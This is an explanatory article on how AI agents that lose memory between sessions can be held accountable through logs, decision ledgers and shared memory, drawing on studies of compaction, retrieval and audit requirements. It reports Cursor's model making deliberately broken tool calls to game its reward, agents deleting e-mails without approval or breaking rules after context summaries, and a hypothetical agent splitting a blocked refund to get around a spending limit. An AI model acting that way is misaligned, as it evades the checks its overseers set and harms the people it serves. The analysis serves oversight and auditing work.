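# Accountability for AI agents that reset between sessions: logs, decision ledgers and shared memory

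## What does an AI agent lose when a session ends, and what does accountability require?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out, for example by looking up an order, editing a file, sending an e-mail or paying out money. Companies use agents in customer service, programming, finance and healthcare. An agent works in sessions, which are continuous runs that start either empty or with freshly loaded information. Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. An agent can use what a manager told it yesterday, or what it told a customer, only if something outside the language model stored that information.

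An agent that loses its memory between sessions is hard to hold accountable in the everyday sense, which requires those who act to explain themselves afterwards and answer for what they did. A person who makes a promise on Monday is usually still around on Tuesday and remembers it. Developers of AI agents have tried to make up for the missing memory with external records, but how far such records can replace it is an open question.

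In a simple example, a shop's support agent promises a customer a refund of 300 euros on Monday. That evening a manager caps refunds at 200 euros but exempts promises already made. When the customer writes again on Tuesday, a new session starts with none of this information. The customer should still get 300 euros, while anyone who first asks on Tuesday should get at most 200. To handle both cases correctly, the agent needs the promise, the cap, the exemption and the order in which they came.

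### Weights, context and harness

A language model consists of numbers, its weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well and behaves roughly as its developer wants. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, write what the finished model computes as

$P(\text{token}_{t+1} \mid \text{tokens}_{\le t}, \theta)$

This is the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the tokens so far and the weights $\theta$. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The output of a call therefore depends on the weights, the input text and chance. An earlier conversation can influence it only through the weights or the input text.

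The text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. In early 2026, *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reported that several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens; two million is about 25 novels. But something still has to put the text into the window, however large it is.

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and stores its records. On Monday the shop's harness sends the model some standing instructions, a list of tools and the customer's first message, and the model produces a reply. When the customer writes back, the harness sends the whole exchange again with the new message at the end. If the model's output contains a request to look up the order, the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The conversation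 seems continuous only because of this resending, since the model itself retains nothing between replies, even when they are a minute apart.

When the session closes, a basic harness discards the assembled text. According to *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), the agent then loses the observations it gathered, the tool results it relied on and the sub-goals it gave up. In the shop's case, it loses the promise, the order details behind it and any reason for choosing 300 euros. The weights, standing instructions and tools survive, as do the effects the agent has already had on the outside world. The survey treats such effects (a payment, a deleted file, a message) as "external commitments", which the agent often cannot undo because it does not own them. On Tuesday the customer still has the promise in her inbox, but the shop's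 agent has no record of it.

A stateless agent carries nothing from one session to the next unless outside software supplies it. Ding and colleagues point out that this lets a designer check one session at a time, since no old permission or planted falsehood can carry over from an earlier one. The same separation also means the agent loses what happened in earlier sessions.

### Do deployed models now learn between sessions?

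If the manager had typed the new cap into Monday's session while it was still running, later replies in that session would probably have respected it, because the input for each reply would have included that sentence. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights $\theta$, and its effect ends once the sentence drops out of the input. For the learning to last, either the weights must change or a harness must supply the sentence again in every session.

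Developers have good reasons not to change the weights after every chat. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and a model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones. Transformer reported that in most of the products people use, the weights are frozen at release, and what looks like memory of a user is a separate database that the software reads. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* similarly describes companies collecting feedback, training a new version and evaluating it before release, and adds that they disclose little about how often they do this.

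In at least one clear exception, an agent's weights can change between Monday's session and Tuesday's. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its Composer model on the behaviour of its users. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. One round takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

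However, this training changes a single model that all those users share, based on what pleased or annoyed them in bulk. A promise to one customer would be a sentence among billions of tokens, and nothing in the procedure would preserve it. The method is better suited to correcting the model's general behavior. For example, Composer at one stage learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those cases. Cursor's engineers noticed and began to count them as failures. That correction lasts and reaches every later session of every user, but people had to find the fault and rewrite the reward.

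Several companies are trying to build agents that learn at the level of a single customer or firm. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around agents that improve from their own experience, although some of these agents use stored notes or revised instructions and leave the weights unchanged. One startup, Engram, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into the weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model found an internal pattern associated with unfinished answers, weakened it, and became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. That is a laboratory result about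 mathematical skill, and none of these cases is a deployed agent that stores the details of a customer's chat, such as a refund, in its weights by the next day.

The weights are probably not the right place to store a refund promise anyway. The LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good* argues that notes and documentation can give a model the right information, while real gains in capability require the next model. A refund promise is information, and other people also need to be able to read it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, observe that it is currently difficult or impossible to find where in a model a particular memory sits, so a manager who wanted to check the exemption could not look it up there. Frequent retraining would also make past answers harder to explain, because if the weights changed overnight, rerunning Monday's conversation on Tuesday's model is poor evidence of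 why Monday's model answered as it did.

### What accountability asks for

In politics, "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to test. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. It need not be the actor's principal, the person or organisation the actor works for. In the refund case, the shop is the agent's principal, but a consumer court could be the forum.

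Two of Bovens's clarifications matter a good deal for software. Openness alone does not amount to accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it or the actor to respond. A shop that stored every word its agent ever produced would have auditability, meaning enough trustworthy evidence for others to check the agent's conduct, and might still hold nobody to account. Nor is control the same thing. A program that blocks every refund above 200 euros directs what the agent can do without anybody explaining anything to anybody. (It would also block the 300 euros that the shop owes.)

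For an agent that resets, the definition splits into separate demands that call for different records. The first is to establish what happened. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press work on accountability quotes the political scientist Olsen (2015), whose description of accountability starts with "establishing facts" and then moves to standards and sanctions. A log serves this purpose by recording the messages, tool calls and times from which somebody can later reconstruct events.

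The second demand is that an agent keep its commitments. This is not among Bovens's criteria, which concern past conduct, so a forum can hold an actor to account even if the actor breaks every promise. The older practice behind the word did include commitments. The Oxford handbook chapter *Public Accountability* traces the idea to bookkeeping, where giving an account began with a list of what one owned and owed, including promises and agreements. Commitments also matter in practice, because if an agent cannot know which obligations bind it today, a forum will keep finding the same breach for the same reason. A decision ledger addresses this by recording the decisions in force, who made each one, what it covers and what replaced it. When a new decision replaces an old one, the old entry stays visible, a practice known as supersession.

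Accountability is also meant to correct future conduct. Bovens notes that a minister who has had to defend a policy in parliament may adjust it, and that others adjust theirs in advance because they expect the same questions. When an agent forgets between sessions, criticism from one session doesn't reach the next. Shared memory is meant to solve this by storing facts and lessons that several agents or sessions read to inform later work. Its entries are advice about how to do the job better, while entries in a decision ledger are binding, or should be.

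The last requirement is that the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether this belongs in the definition of accountability, and Bovens sides with those who include it. In his view, the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He counts informal consequences, such as damage to a reputation, along with fines and dismissals. A log can show that a penalty is due and a ledger can note a restriction, but a record alone doesn't meet this requirement, because somebody has to decide on the consequences and someone has to bear them. Whether an agent that resets can bear them is a separate dispute.

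### Tuesday morning, with a record missing

With no records, the agent in Tuesday's session has only the customer's word. If it believes her, it pays the right sum, but it will also pay the next person who invents a promise. If it does not believe her, the shop breaks its promise. Part of the danger is that the reply will read equally smoothly in both cases.

Suppose now that the shop has a ledger and a shared memory but no log. The ledger holds the promise, the cap and the exemption, so the current agent pays 300 euros. Then the customer says that Monday's agent also offered free return shipping. The ledger doesn't mention this, and nobody can find out whether the agent never made the offer or the entry is incomplete. Nor can the manager find out why the agent settled on 300 euros in the first place.

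A shop with a log but no ledger has a less obvious problem. Monday's transcript contains the promise but not the cap, which the manager announced by e-mail after the chat ended. A session that searches the transcript will correctly pay this customer 300 euros, but will then wrongly offer 300 to a new customer. Copying the manager's e-mail into the log only helps a little, because a log lists events in order and an agent that reads two conflicting entries may follow the newer one. Here that is the cap, so the agent would give the exempt customer only 200 euros. The older entry applies to her and the newer one to everybody else, and the record needs a statement of scope to make that clear.

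Finally, without shared memory, the customer still gets her money and the transcript can settle the dispute about shipping, but the way the agent works does not improve. Suppose Monday's session learned to check the current limit before offering an amount. Tuesday's session has access to the ledger but opens it only when it is about to pay, so it offers a new customer 300 euros, finds that this exceeds the limit, and has to withdraw the offer. Wednesday's session makes the same mistake. Each refusal follows the rules, but the number of annoyed customers grows.

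### Is the agent the model, or everything around it?

Perrier and Bennett question an assumption behind all this, that an agent with the right records attached can have a past. They argue that agents built on language models stay "ontologically stateless" even with external memory, because the memory never alters the model. In their words, "Memory is just another form of context." The harness adds text, and the model processes it like any other text. The output can therefore still contradict the record, because retrieval was noisy, small changes in wording shifted the answer, or an old entry lost its influence in a long context. The boundaries of the agent also become hard to draw. If two agents run on the same model and read partly overlapping stores, it is unclear whether there are two agents or two views of one.

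They take up objections to this themselves. One is that only function matters, so that nobody need care what the agent "really" is if it does its work. They allow that for some uses the problem may be of little consequence, but think it considerable for complex tasks with high stakes, and they call for measurement. In a follow-up, *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), they separate continuity, the share of questions about earlier steps that an agent answers correctly within one session, from persistence across sessions. To measure persistence, a tester starts the agent several times, obtains from each session a description of its identity, commitments or aims, and measures how far each description lies from the next one. With $\bar{d}$ for the average of these distances and $d_{\max}$ for the largest distance between any two of the descriptions, the score comes to

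$\mathcal{P} = 1-\frac{\bar{d}}{d_{\max}+\epsilon}$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A score near 1 is meant to indicate a stable agent. But with only Monday and Tuesday to compare, the largest distance is the only distance, so the scaling pushes the score to almost 0 however small the difference. Over many sessions, an agent could also score well by describing itself in nearly identical words every morning, even if it had lost the one figure the customer cares about. For accountability, it is more useful to put the ledger entry into the context and count how often the agent pays 300 euros.

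Ding and colleagues, by contrast, include the stores in the system to be examined: retrievable memories, but also task ledgers, permissions, commitments, audit records and shared state. They call an agent "always-on" if it has an identity that survives restarts, owns lasting state that it can change, and uses that state in later action. It does not have to run continuously. Where the state is consequential, they also require temporal accountability: the system should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, and to repair the results if a stored item later turns out to be bad. Bertina and Shakeri take a position between these two views. They argue that a deployed system can have memory even if its model is stateless, but they attribute the stability that users notice to the surrounding infrastructure and deny that there is any inner subject behind it.

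The parties to this dispute agree on the mechanics, and the wider boundary seems better for accountability. Bovens's actor can be an organisation, and organisations survive the departure of their members. He describes officials who leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly, and the "orphaned decisions" that result. A ministry still has its obligations, and the file that records them, after the clerk who wrote the letter retires. A new clerk who reads in the file that the ministry owes a citizen 300 euros will nearly always act on it, but Perrier and Bennett warn that a language model may not. How often a model fails to act on such a record is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between models and between harnesses.

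A system also has to qualify for the wider boundary. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded for their survey, 72 dealt with what authorises a stored item to influence an action, and 27 offered a way to roll back its effects. Much of the field has built stores that can retrieve a promise but provide no way to check whether it still holds. The shop's agent has no store at all when it starts on Tuesday. By Ding and colleagues' test, it is an episodic system with the same weights as Monday's, and Perrier and Bennett would agree.

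## How does a new session recover what earlier sessions knew?

To give a new session information from earlier ones, the harness can load notes that people or earlier sessions wrote, search a store of saved memories, or build a fresh view from the complete log of events. Each method loses different information. Even when the model receives the right information, it may not act on it, and several experiments from 2026 measured how often that happens.

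### Notes and instruction files

The most direct method is for each session to leave written notes for the next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, needed this for programming projects too large for one session. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares the sessions to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Given only a general instruction to build a web application, the agent often attempted everything at once and ran out of context midway, so the next session had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, a new session would see that a lot already worked and prematurely declare the job done.

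Anthropic's engineers responded by giving the first session a different task from all later ones. It writes a progress file, a list of the features the finished product needs, and a script that sets up the working environment. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. The first session also makes the first entry in git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project's files. Each later session reads the progress file and the git history, works on one feature, and leaves behind tidy code and a written update. The feature list makes it harder to mistake a half-built product for a complete one. It is in JSON, a strict data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it in that format, according to a talk summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026).

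Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with instructions that people have written in a file called CLAUDE.md and notes that the agent itself has written about corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes. Many other agents read a similar instruction file named AGENTS.md. In the shop, the manager could write the cap and the exemption in the instruction file, and Monday's session could record the promise in its notes.

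More text does not always help an agent. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents solved slightly fewer programming tasks when given instruction files written by a language model. With files written by developers, they solved slightly more, and costs went up by about 20%.

The main weakness of notes is that somebody has to choose what to keep before knowing what the next session will need. Monday's session might write "refund agreed with customer" and leave out that the refund was 300 euros. Later sessions then can't recover the amount from the conversation unless somebody kept the original.

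The same choice comes up inside a long session. When the text approaches the limit of the context window, many harnesses perform compaction, in which a model summarises the older part and the agent continues with the summary in its place. In a later account of its programming harness, Anthropic compares this with a full reset, where a fresh agent starts from a structured handover note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its own estimate of the limit. Unlike compaction, a reset fixed this, but it required more coordination and tokens and added delay. A handover procedure can become unnecessary when the model changes. The next model, Opus 4.5, largely lacked the tendency, and the engineer who had built the harness dropped the resets.

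### What summaries leave out

A summary written to support a task tends to include the task but omit the conditions attached to it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it to wait for the user's approval before acting. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a neutral prompt such as "continue", it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions.

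Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different instructions of this kind in long conversations and work histories. The summarisers they tested kept 17% on average, but GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and under 7% in another. Retention also depended heavily on length. On one set of histories, it was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the text grew towards 100,000.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern with company rules, such as a ban on e-mailing anyone outside the firm. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, agents broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when nobody had stated a rule. All of these violations after compaction came from summaries that omitted the rule, and agents broke the rule in 38% of those cases. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it.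 GLM-5.1 rarely broke a rule when working from its own summaries, but did so 53% of the time with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so 30% is probably higher than longer summaries would produce. When Chen cut the summary from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations rose most for the local rules a shop depends on, such as a spending limit. They rose by 50 percentage points for these rules, compared with 6 for general safety norms, which the models tend to respect unprompted.

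The remedy in both studies is to keep such rules out of the summary and add them back separately. Chen reinserted each rule word for word after compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the instructions and append them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. The shop should therefore preserve the cap and the exemption in their original wording, whatever happens to the rest of the chat.

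### Searching a memory store

A shop with thousands of customers can't load every note into every session. The usual alternative is retrieval. The harness cuts past material into short passages and uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer writes, the harness converts the message in the same way and compares it with every stored passage, commonly by

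$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$

where $q$ is the list for the message and $d$ the list for a passage. It then puts the passages with the highest scores, perhaps the best five, into the context.

If the customer asks where her 300 euros are, Monday's promise will probably score well. The manager's e-mail may not, because a dozen other chats about refunds resemble her question more closely. The harness might also have split the e-mail into two passages and retrieve only the one with the cap, missing the exemption. The agent would then offer 200 euros based on a genuine record. Ding and colleagues describe a further loss in stores that merge several memories into one to save space. The merged version can lack the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall.

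Some harnesses search memory automatically, while others let the agent decide when to search. In programming, agents that have to look up a project's rules for contributors often fail to do so. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, told agents where such rules were and asked them to look before starting. The agents tried to fetch the rules in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the text in 12.6%, partly because the harness cut off long outputs. Attempt rates ranged from under 3% to over 75%, depending on the model and the harness. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave no such prompt, and the agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs. Both studies tested project documents rather than memories of earlier sessions, but an agent that must choose to search its memory can also fail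 to search. A refund cap that applies to every customer is therefore safer in a file that the harness always loads.

Companies still rely heavily on retrieval. *Stateless Decision Memory for Enterprise AI Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026) attributes this to properties that have little to do with how well an agent remembers. The harness can repeat a search later because searching does not alter the stored documents, and no session depends on a memory that other sessions keep rewriting. Srinivasan's proposal tries to keep these advantages without using a similarity score to choose what the agent sees.

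### Rebuilding a view from the event log

In this approach, the harness records every event in an append-only log as the agent works, and earlier events are read back from the log when needed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service that works this way. The log is stored outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event. The agent can also request part of the log, such as the events just before a certain action. If a summary omits something, the agent can still retrieve it from the log.

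The log of a long case may be too large to load, or too cluttered to be useful, so something still has to condense it. Srinivasan distinguishes two ways of doing so. Running summaries update the memory at every event:

$m_k = U(m_{k-1}, e_k)$

Here $e_k$ is the latest event, $m_{k-1}$ is the memory before it, and $U$ is the update, usually a call to a language model. The memory after the ninetieth event has been through ninety rewrites, and each of them worked from the previous summary and not from the original events. The alternative leaves the log alone until the agent has to decide something, and then builds one view:

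$M = \pi(E, T, B)$

$E$ is the whole log $(e_1, \dots, e_n)$, $T$ is the task, $B$ is a size budget in characters, and $\pi$ is a single call to a language model. The model is instructed to provide facts, reasoning and notes on the applicable regulations. It must copy amounts and dates exactly, cite the event number for each claim, and write "unknown" where the log doesn't contain the answer.

Including $T$ means that the model knows the task when it chooses what to keep from the records. On Monday evening, a running summary of the shop's business might reduce the manager's e-mail to "refunds now capped at 200 euros" and leave out the exemption, because nothing yet suggests that it will matter. A view built on Tuesday for the task "decide this customer's refund" starts from the original e-mail, which the model reads already knowing the question.

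The single view is also easier to audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know why the agent believed the limit was 200 euros. With running summaries, that sentence may have entered at any update and changed at any later one, so the auditor has to trace it back through the chain. Srinivasan's test cases had between 82 and 96 events, so the auditor would have to inspect 83 to 97 model calls, including the final decision. With a single view, the auditor inspects two calls, one that built the view and one that made the decision. The model can make mistakes in the event numbers it writes, but the auditor can check each number by looking up one log entry, provided the log itself is good evidence.

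### Srinivasan's experiment

Srinivasan compared the two methods on ten constructed cases, five mortgage applications and five insurance claims, each about 27,000 characters long. Claude Haiku 4.5 processed the cases under three memory budgets. Factual precision is the share of required facts, such as amounts and dates, that the output recovered. A model from the same family graded the coherence of the reasoning.

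| Memory budget | Method | Factual precision | Reasoning coherence | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,338 characters | Single view | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,338 characters | Running summaries | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 5,352 characters | Single view | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5,352 characters | Running summaries | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 13,381 characters | Single view | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
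| 13,381 characters | Running summaries | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The two methods did not differ significantly on any measure at the two larger budgets. At the tightest budget, where the memory had to be a twentieth of the length of the case, the single view scored 0.52 higher than running summaries in factual precision (p = 0.0014) and 0.53 higher in reasoning coherence (p = 0.0034). It also led to the right decision in all ten cases, while running summaries did so in half, but with so few cases this difference was just short of significant (p = 0.065). Srinivasan attributes the single view's advantage to the information that running summaries lose at each update under a tight budget, which adds up over some ninety updates.

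The single view was about seven times faster than running summaries at the tightest budget and fifteen times faster at the middle one, because it needs only one call instead of one per event. At the largest budget it was slower, taking 87 seconds compared with 57.

In a second test, Srinivasan checked whether the same log always produces the same view, running each case ten times at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model pick the most probable token every time. The results were still not byte-identical. On three large cases, no two of the ten views were identical, although their first 200 characters matched. Srinivasan attributes this to rounding and to how the provider's servers batch requests.

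Srinivasan argues that one call leaves less room for such drift than a long chain. If each call independently had a 0.99 probability of reproducing its earlier output, a chain of ninety would do so with probability $0.99^{90}$, or about 0.40. But the measurements don't confirm this claim. Srinivasan replayed running summaries on only two small cases, and in both the opening 200 characters of the single view varied more, by about 4% and 8% on average, against 1% and 0% for the running summaries. Nobody has yet measured the large cases, where a long chain should do worst.

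A team can avoid part of this problem by saving the view that the agent read, which takes up a few thousand characters. It then doesn't need a replay to establish what the model was given on a particular day.

The experiment is small, covering ten cases, two fields and one family of models, with a single summarising baseline. That baseline rewrote its memory after every event. A harness that summarises only when the window fills up would do so far less often and would probably lose less. The method also requires the whole log to fit into one call. For longer logs, Srinivasan expects to need intermediate views, which would bring back some of the problems with chains. The test cases, at 27,000 characters, were short enough for a current model to read whole. The tight budget therefore imitates a much longer case, and whether a real one would give the same result remains to be shown.

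### Do agents follow the rules they reload?

Perrier and Bennett warn that a model may not act on a record in its context, and this applies to all of these methods. Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, because a program can often check whether code obeys a rule.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports the cleanest test of whether agents follow a rule reloaded from a file. McMillan put one trivial rule in CLAUDE.md, that every new or modified function must begin with a certain comment, and ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Agents never wrote the comment without the file, but 67.7% of functions had it in the reference condition with the file. Reloading the rule clearly changed what the agents did, though about a third of functions still lacked the comment.

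McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule from top to bottom, spread the instructions over several files, and in some runs added a second file that contradicted the rule. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance, although the study could have missed effects of position or splitting smaller than about six percentage points. The task mattered much more, with compliance at 84% when the agent built a simple button and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, with the odds about 5.6% lower for each additional function. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and it was uneven, so it needs a separate test.

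Agents follow rules from real projects about as well. Voria and colleagues took 2,053 instructions from the instruction files of software projects and checked whether changes that agents later made there complied with them. Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Many instructions were checked against only one or two changes, but the split persisted among those checked against at least five. In a sample of the checking programs, only 71% tested the instruction faithfully. The study also didn't test agents without the instruction files, so some of the compliance may reflect what they would have done anyway.

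Dang and colleagues compared agents that had to find a project's rules themselves with agents that were told to read them in a local file. They turned 823 rules from 12 projects into automatic checks and ran 500 programming tasks with four models and two harnesses. Agents that had to find the rules complied with 56% to 58% of those that applied, depending on the harness. With the local file, compliance rose to 64% to 67%. Agents opened the file in 92% of runs, nearly all of its content reached their context, and most of the remaining violations happened with the rule in context. Failure to find the rules therefore explains only part of the problem.

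Agents follow some rules much less often than others. In the same study, compliance with conventions for recording changes rose from about 60% to nearly 90% once the rules were in the local file, but compliance with rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, stayed at around 30% or lower. Yang and colleagues studied rules on AI-assisted contributions in 106 tasks. Quoting the rule in a file that the harness loads automatically raised disclosure to between 60% and 77% for three of four agents. When a project banned AI contributions altogether and the file quoted the ban, agents refused in 0% to 10% of runs. Even after a message that named the violation and asked the agent to withdraw its work, at most 23% of runs ended in compliance.

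Differences between the tests may explain why these results differ from Chen's, where agents with the rule in context never broke it. Chen's agents faced one request and one forbidden action, McMillan's had to remember a chore up to 25 times in the middle of other work, and Yang and colleagues' had to abandon the task they had been given. A refund cap is closest to Chen's spending limit, so an agent with the cap in context will probably respect it in a short chat. Whether the agent will also apply the exemption is less certain, since none of these experiments tested a rule with an exception that depends on the date of a promise. For similar reasons, Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can block it, for anything the agent must not do.

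## What must a log record to show what an agent did?

Suppose the shop's agent pays the customer her 300 euros on Tuesday, and months later an accountant asks whether it was allowed to. Later sessions have no memory of the payment, so the accountant depends on the log, which may contain thousands of entries and still not show whether the payment was allowed.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what a log needs by starting from the result that an audit should produce. They write this result as a verdict with five parts:

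$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$

Here $s$ is the action being examined, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is whether it complied with a stated policy, $r$ is the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from later changes. In the accountant's case, $s$ is the payment of 300 euros, $c$ includes Monday's promise and any approval by a manager, and $r$ runs from the payment tool back through the agent to the person who approved the payment. The accountant wants to find out $\nu$, whether the payment complied with the policy.

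The paper argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. It uses "accountability" to mean that an auditor can determine compliance and assign responsibility. This is a weaker requirement than Bovens's because nobody has to justify their actions or face consequences.

### Five things an auditor needs

Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record. For the action $s$, Nian and colleagues call it action recoverability, and they measure it in two ways. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

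$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{relevant actions with at least one recorded field}}{\text{all relevant actions that took place}}$

Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for those actions. An entry that reads "refund tool called, 09:14" covers the payment but leaves out the order, the amount and whether the payment went through. A log with an entry like this for every action has perfect coverage but is nearly useless. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace agents' actions, lists what the record of a tool call should hold: the tool, its schema (the format of the inputs it accepts), the values passed to it, the result, and the later steps that used the result. For an agent that resets, it makes sense to add the session, the model version and the text that the harness loaded, because otherwise nobody can tell what information the agent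 had when it issued the refund.

A team can't calculate the coverage rate from the log alone, because the denominator is the number of actions the agent actually took. The team can measure coverage in a test where it knows every action, or by comparing the log with a record from another source.

The context $c$ requires lifecycle coverage, meaning that the log records the phases of a run and not just its successful steps. According to Nian and colleagues, current logs often omit retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose the shop's agent tries to pay a refund of 300 euros, a spending limit blocks it, and the agent then pays 200 and 100 euros separately. A log of completed payments would contain two refunds that each respect the limit. It would also need to include the blocked attempt to show that the agent got around the limit. Similarly, if a log has no approval phase, a reader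 can't tell whether nobody gave approval or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but treat this as an open problem.

For $\nu$, the record must have policy checkability, which means it contains enough for a program to determine whether the action complied. The framework covers structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval", but not rules that depend on meaning, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer". It covers a promise only once somebody has stated it as a rule with a customer and an amount.

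Responsibility attribution, the property behind $r$, means tracing an action from the component that carried it out back to whoever started it. If the support agent asks a separate billing agent to pay, and the log names only the billing agent, an investigator may spend days on the wrong component. Finally, $\sigma$ requires evidence integrity, because without it someone could have changed any of the other evidence.

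Nian and colleagues argue convincingly that all five properties are necessary, because each can fail while the others hold. Their case that five are enough is weaker. They show that some candidates for a sixth, such as timeliness, fit under the existing five, but acknowledge that they have no formal proof. They derived the five properties from the five parts of the verdict, so the match between the two is not separate evidence for the list. They leave it to the people who deploy the system to decide how high each measure must be in practice.

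### One missing field

To apply the exemption for earlier promises, suppose the shop requires a manager to approve any refund above 200 euros before the agent pays it, for that order and amount. After Tuesday's payment, the log looks like this:

| Entry | Time | Event | Recorded fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 15:10 | Promise to customer | Order 4417, 300 euros |
| 2 | Monday 18:30 | New rule | Cap of 200 euros; earlier promises exempt; manager must approve refunds above the cap |
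| 3 | Tuesday 09:14 | Refund | Order 4417, 300 euros, payment succeeded |

The log is accurate, and the accountant can see that the payment exceeded the cap and came after the promise. But she can't tell whether the agent followed the approval rule.

*Auditable Agents* proves the general result. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide a rule $\pi$. If any of these fields is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the outcome is $\bot$, or undecidable. A rule is decidable only if the relevant entries together contain all of $F_\pi$, so it can't be decided when none of them contains one of the fields.

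Two possible versions of the same Tuesday show why that condition is needed. In one, the manager approved the refund at 09:12, and in the other, nobody asked her. The shop's software has no field for approvals, so it writes the same three entries in both cases. Any method that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict for both. "Complied" would be wrong in the second case and "violated" would be wrong in the first, so the only correct answer is that the log doesn't show whether the agent complied, and adding more entries without an approval field wouldn't change that.

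The two-Tuesdays argument works only if the missing value could change the verdict. If the agent had paid 150 euros, the rule would not have required approval, and an auditor could reach a verdict from the log without the field. Under the proposition, a field that is needed in some cases is needed in every case, which is stricter than an auditor has to be.

The repair is to record the approval as its own event and link the payment to it:

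| Entry | Time | Event | Recorded fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Tuesday 09:12 | Approval | Order 4417, up to 300 euros, manager's account, reason: promise in entry 1 |
| 4 | Tuesday 09:14 | Refund | Order 4417, 300 euros, approval in entry 3, payment succeeded |

Now the accountant can compare the order, the amount and the times. The approval also has to specify what it covers. If entry 3 contained only the word "approved", an agent could attach it to a different order or a larger sum.

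Whether a log entry is good evidence of approval depends on who wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external e-mail. Its agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window, and the agent's log contains that confirmation. But the firm's policy requires an approval from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no such approval, so the e-mail violated the policy. The confirmation in the agent's log shows only that the agent's own interface registered a click under someone's account.

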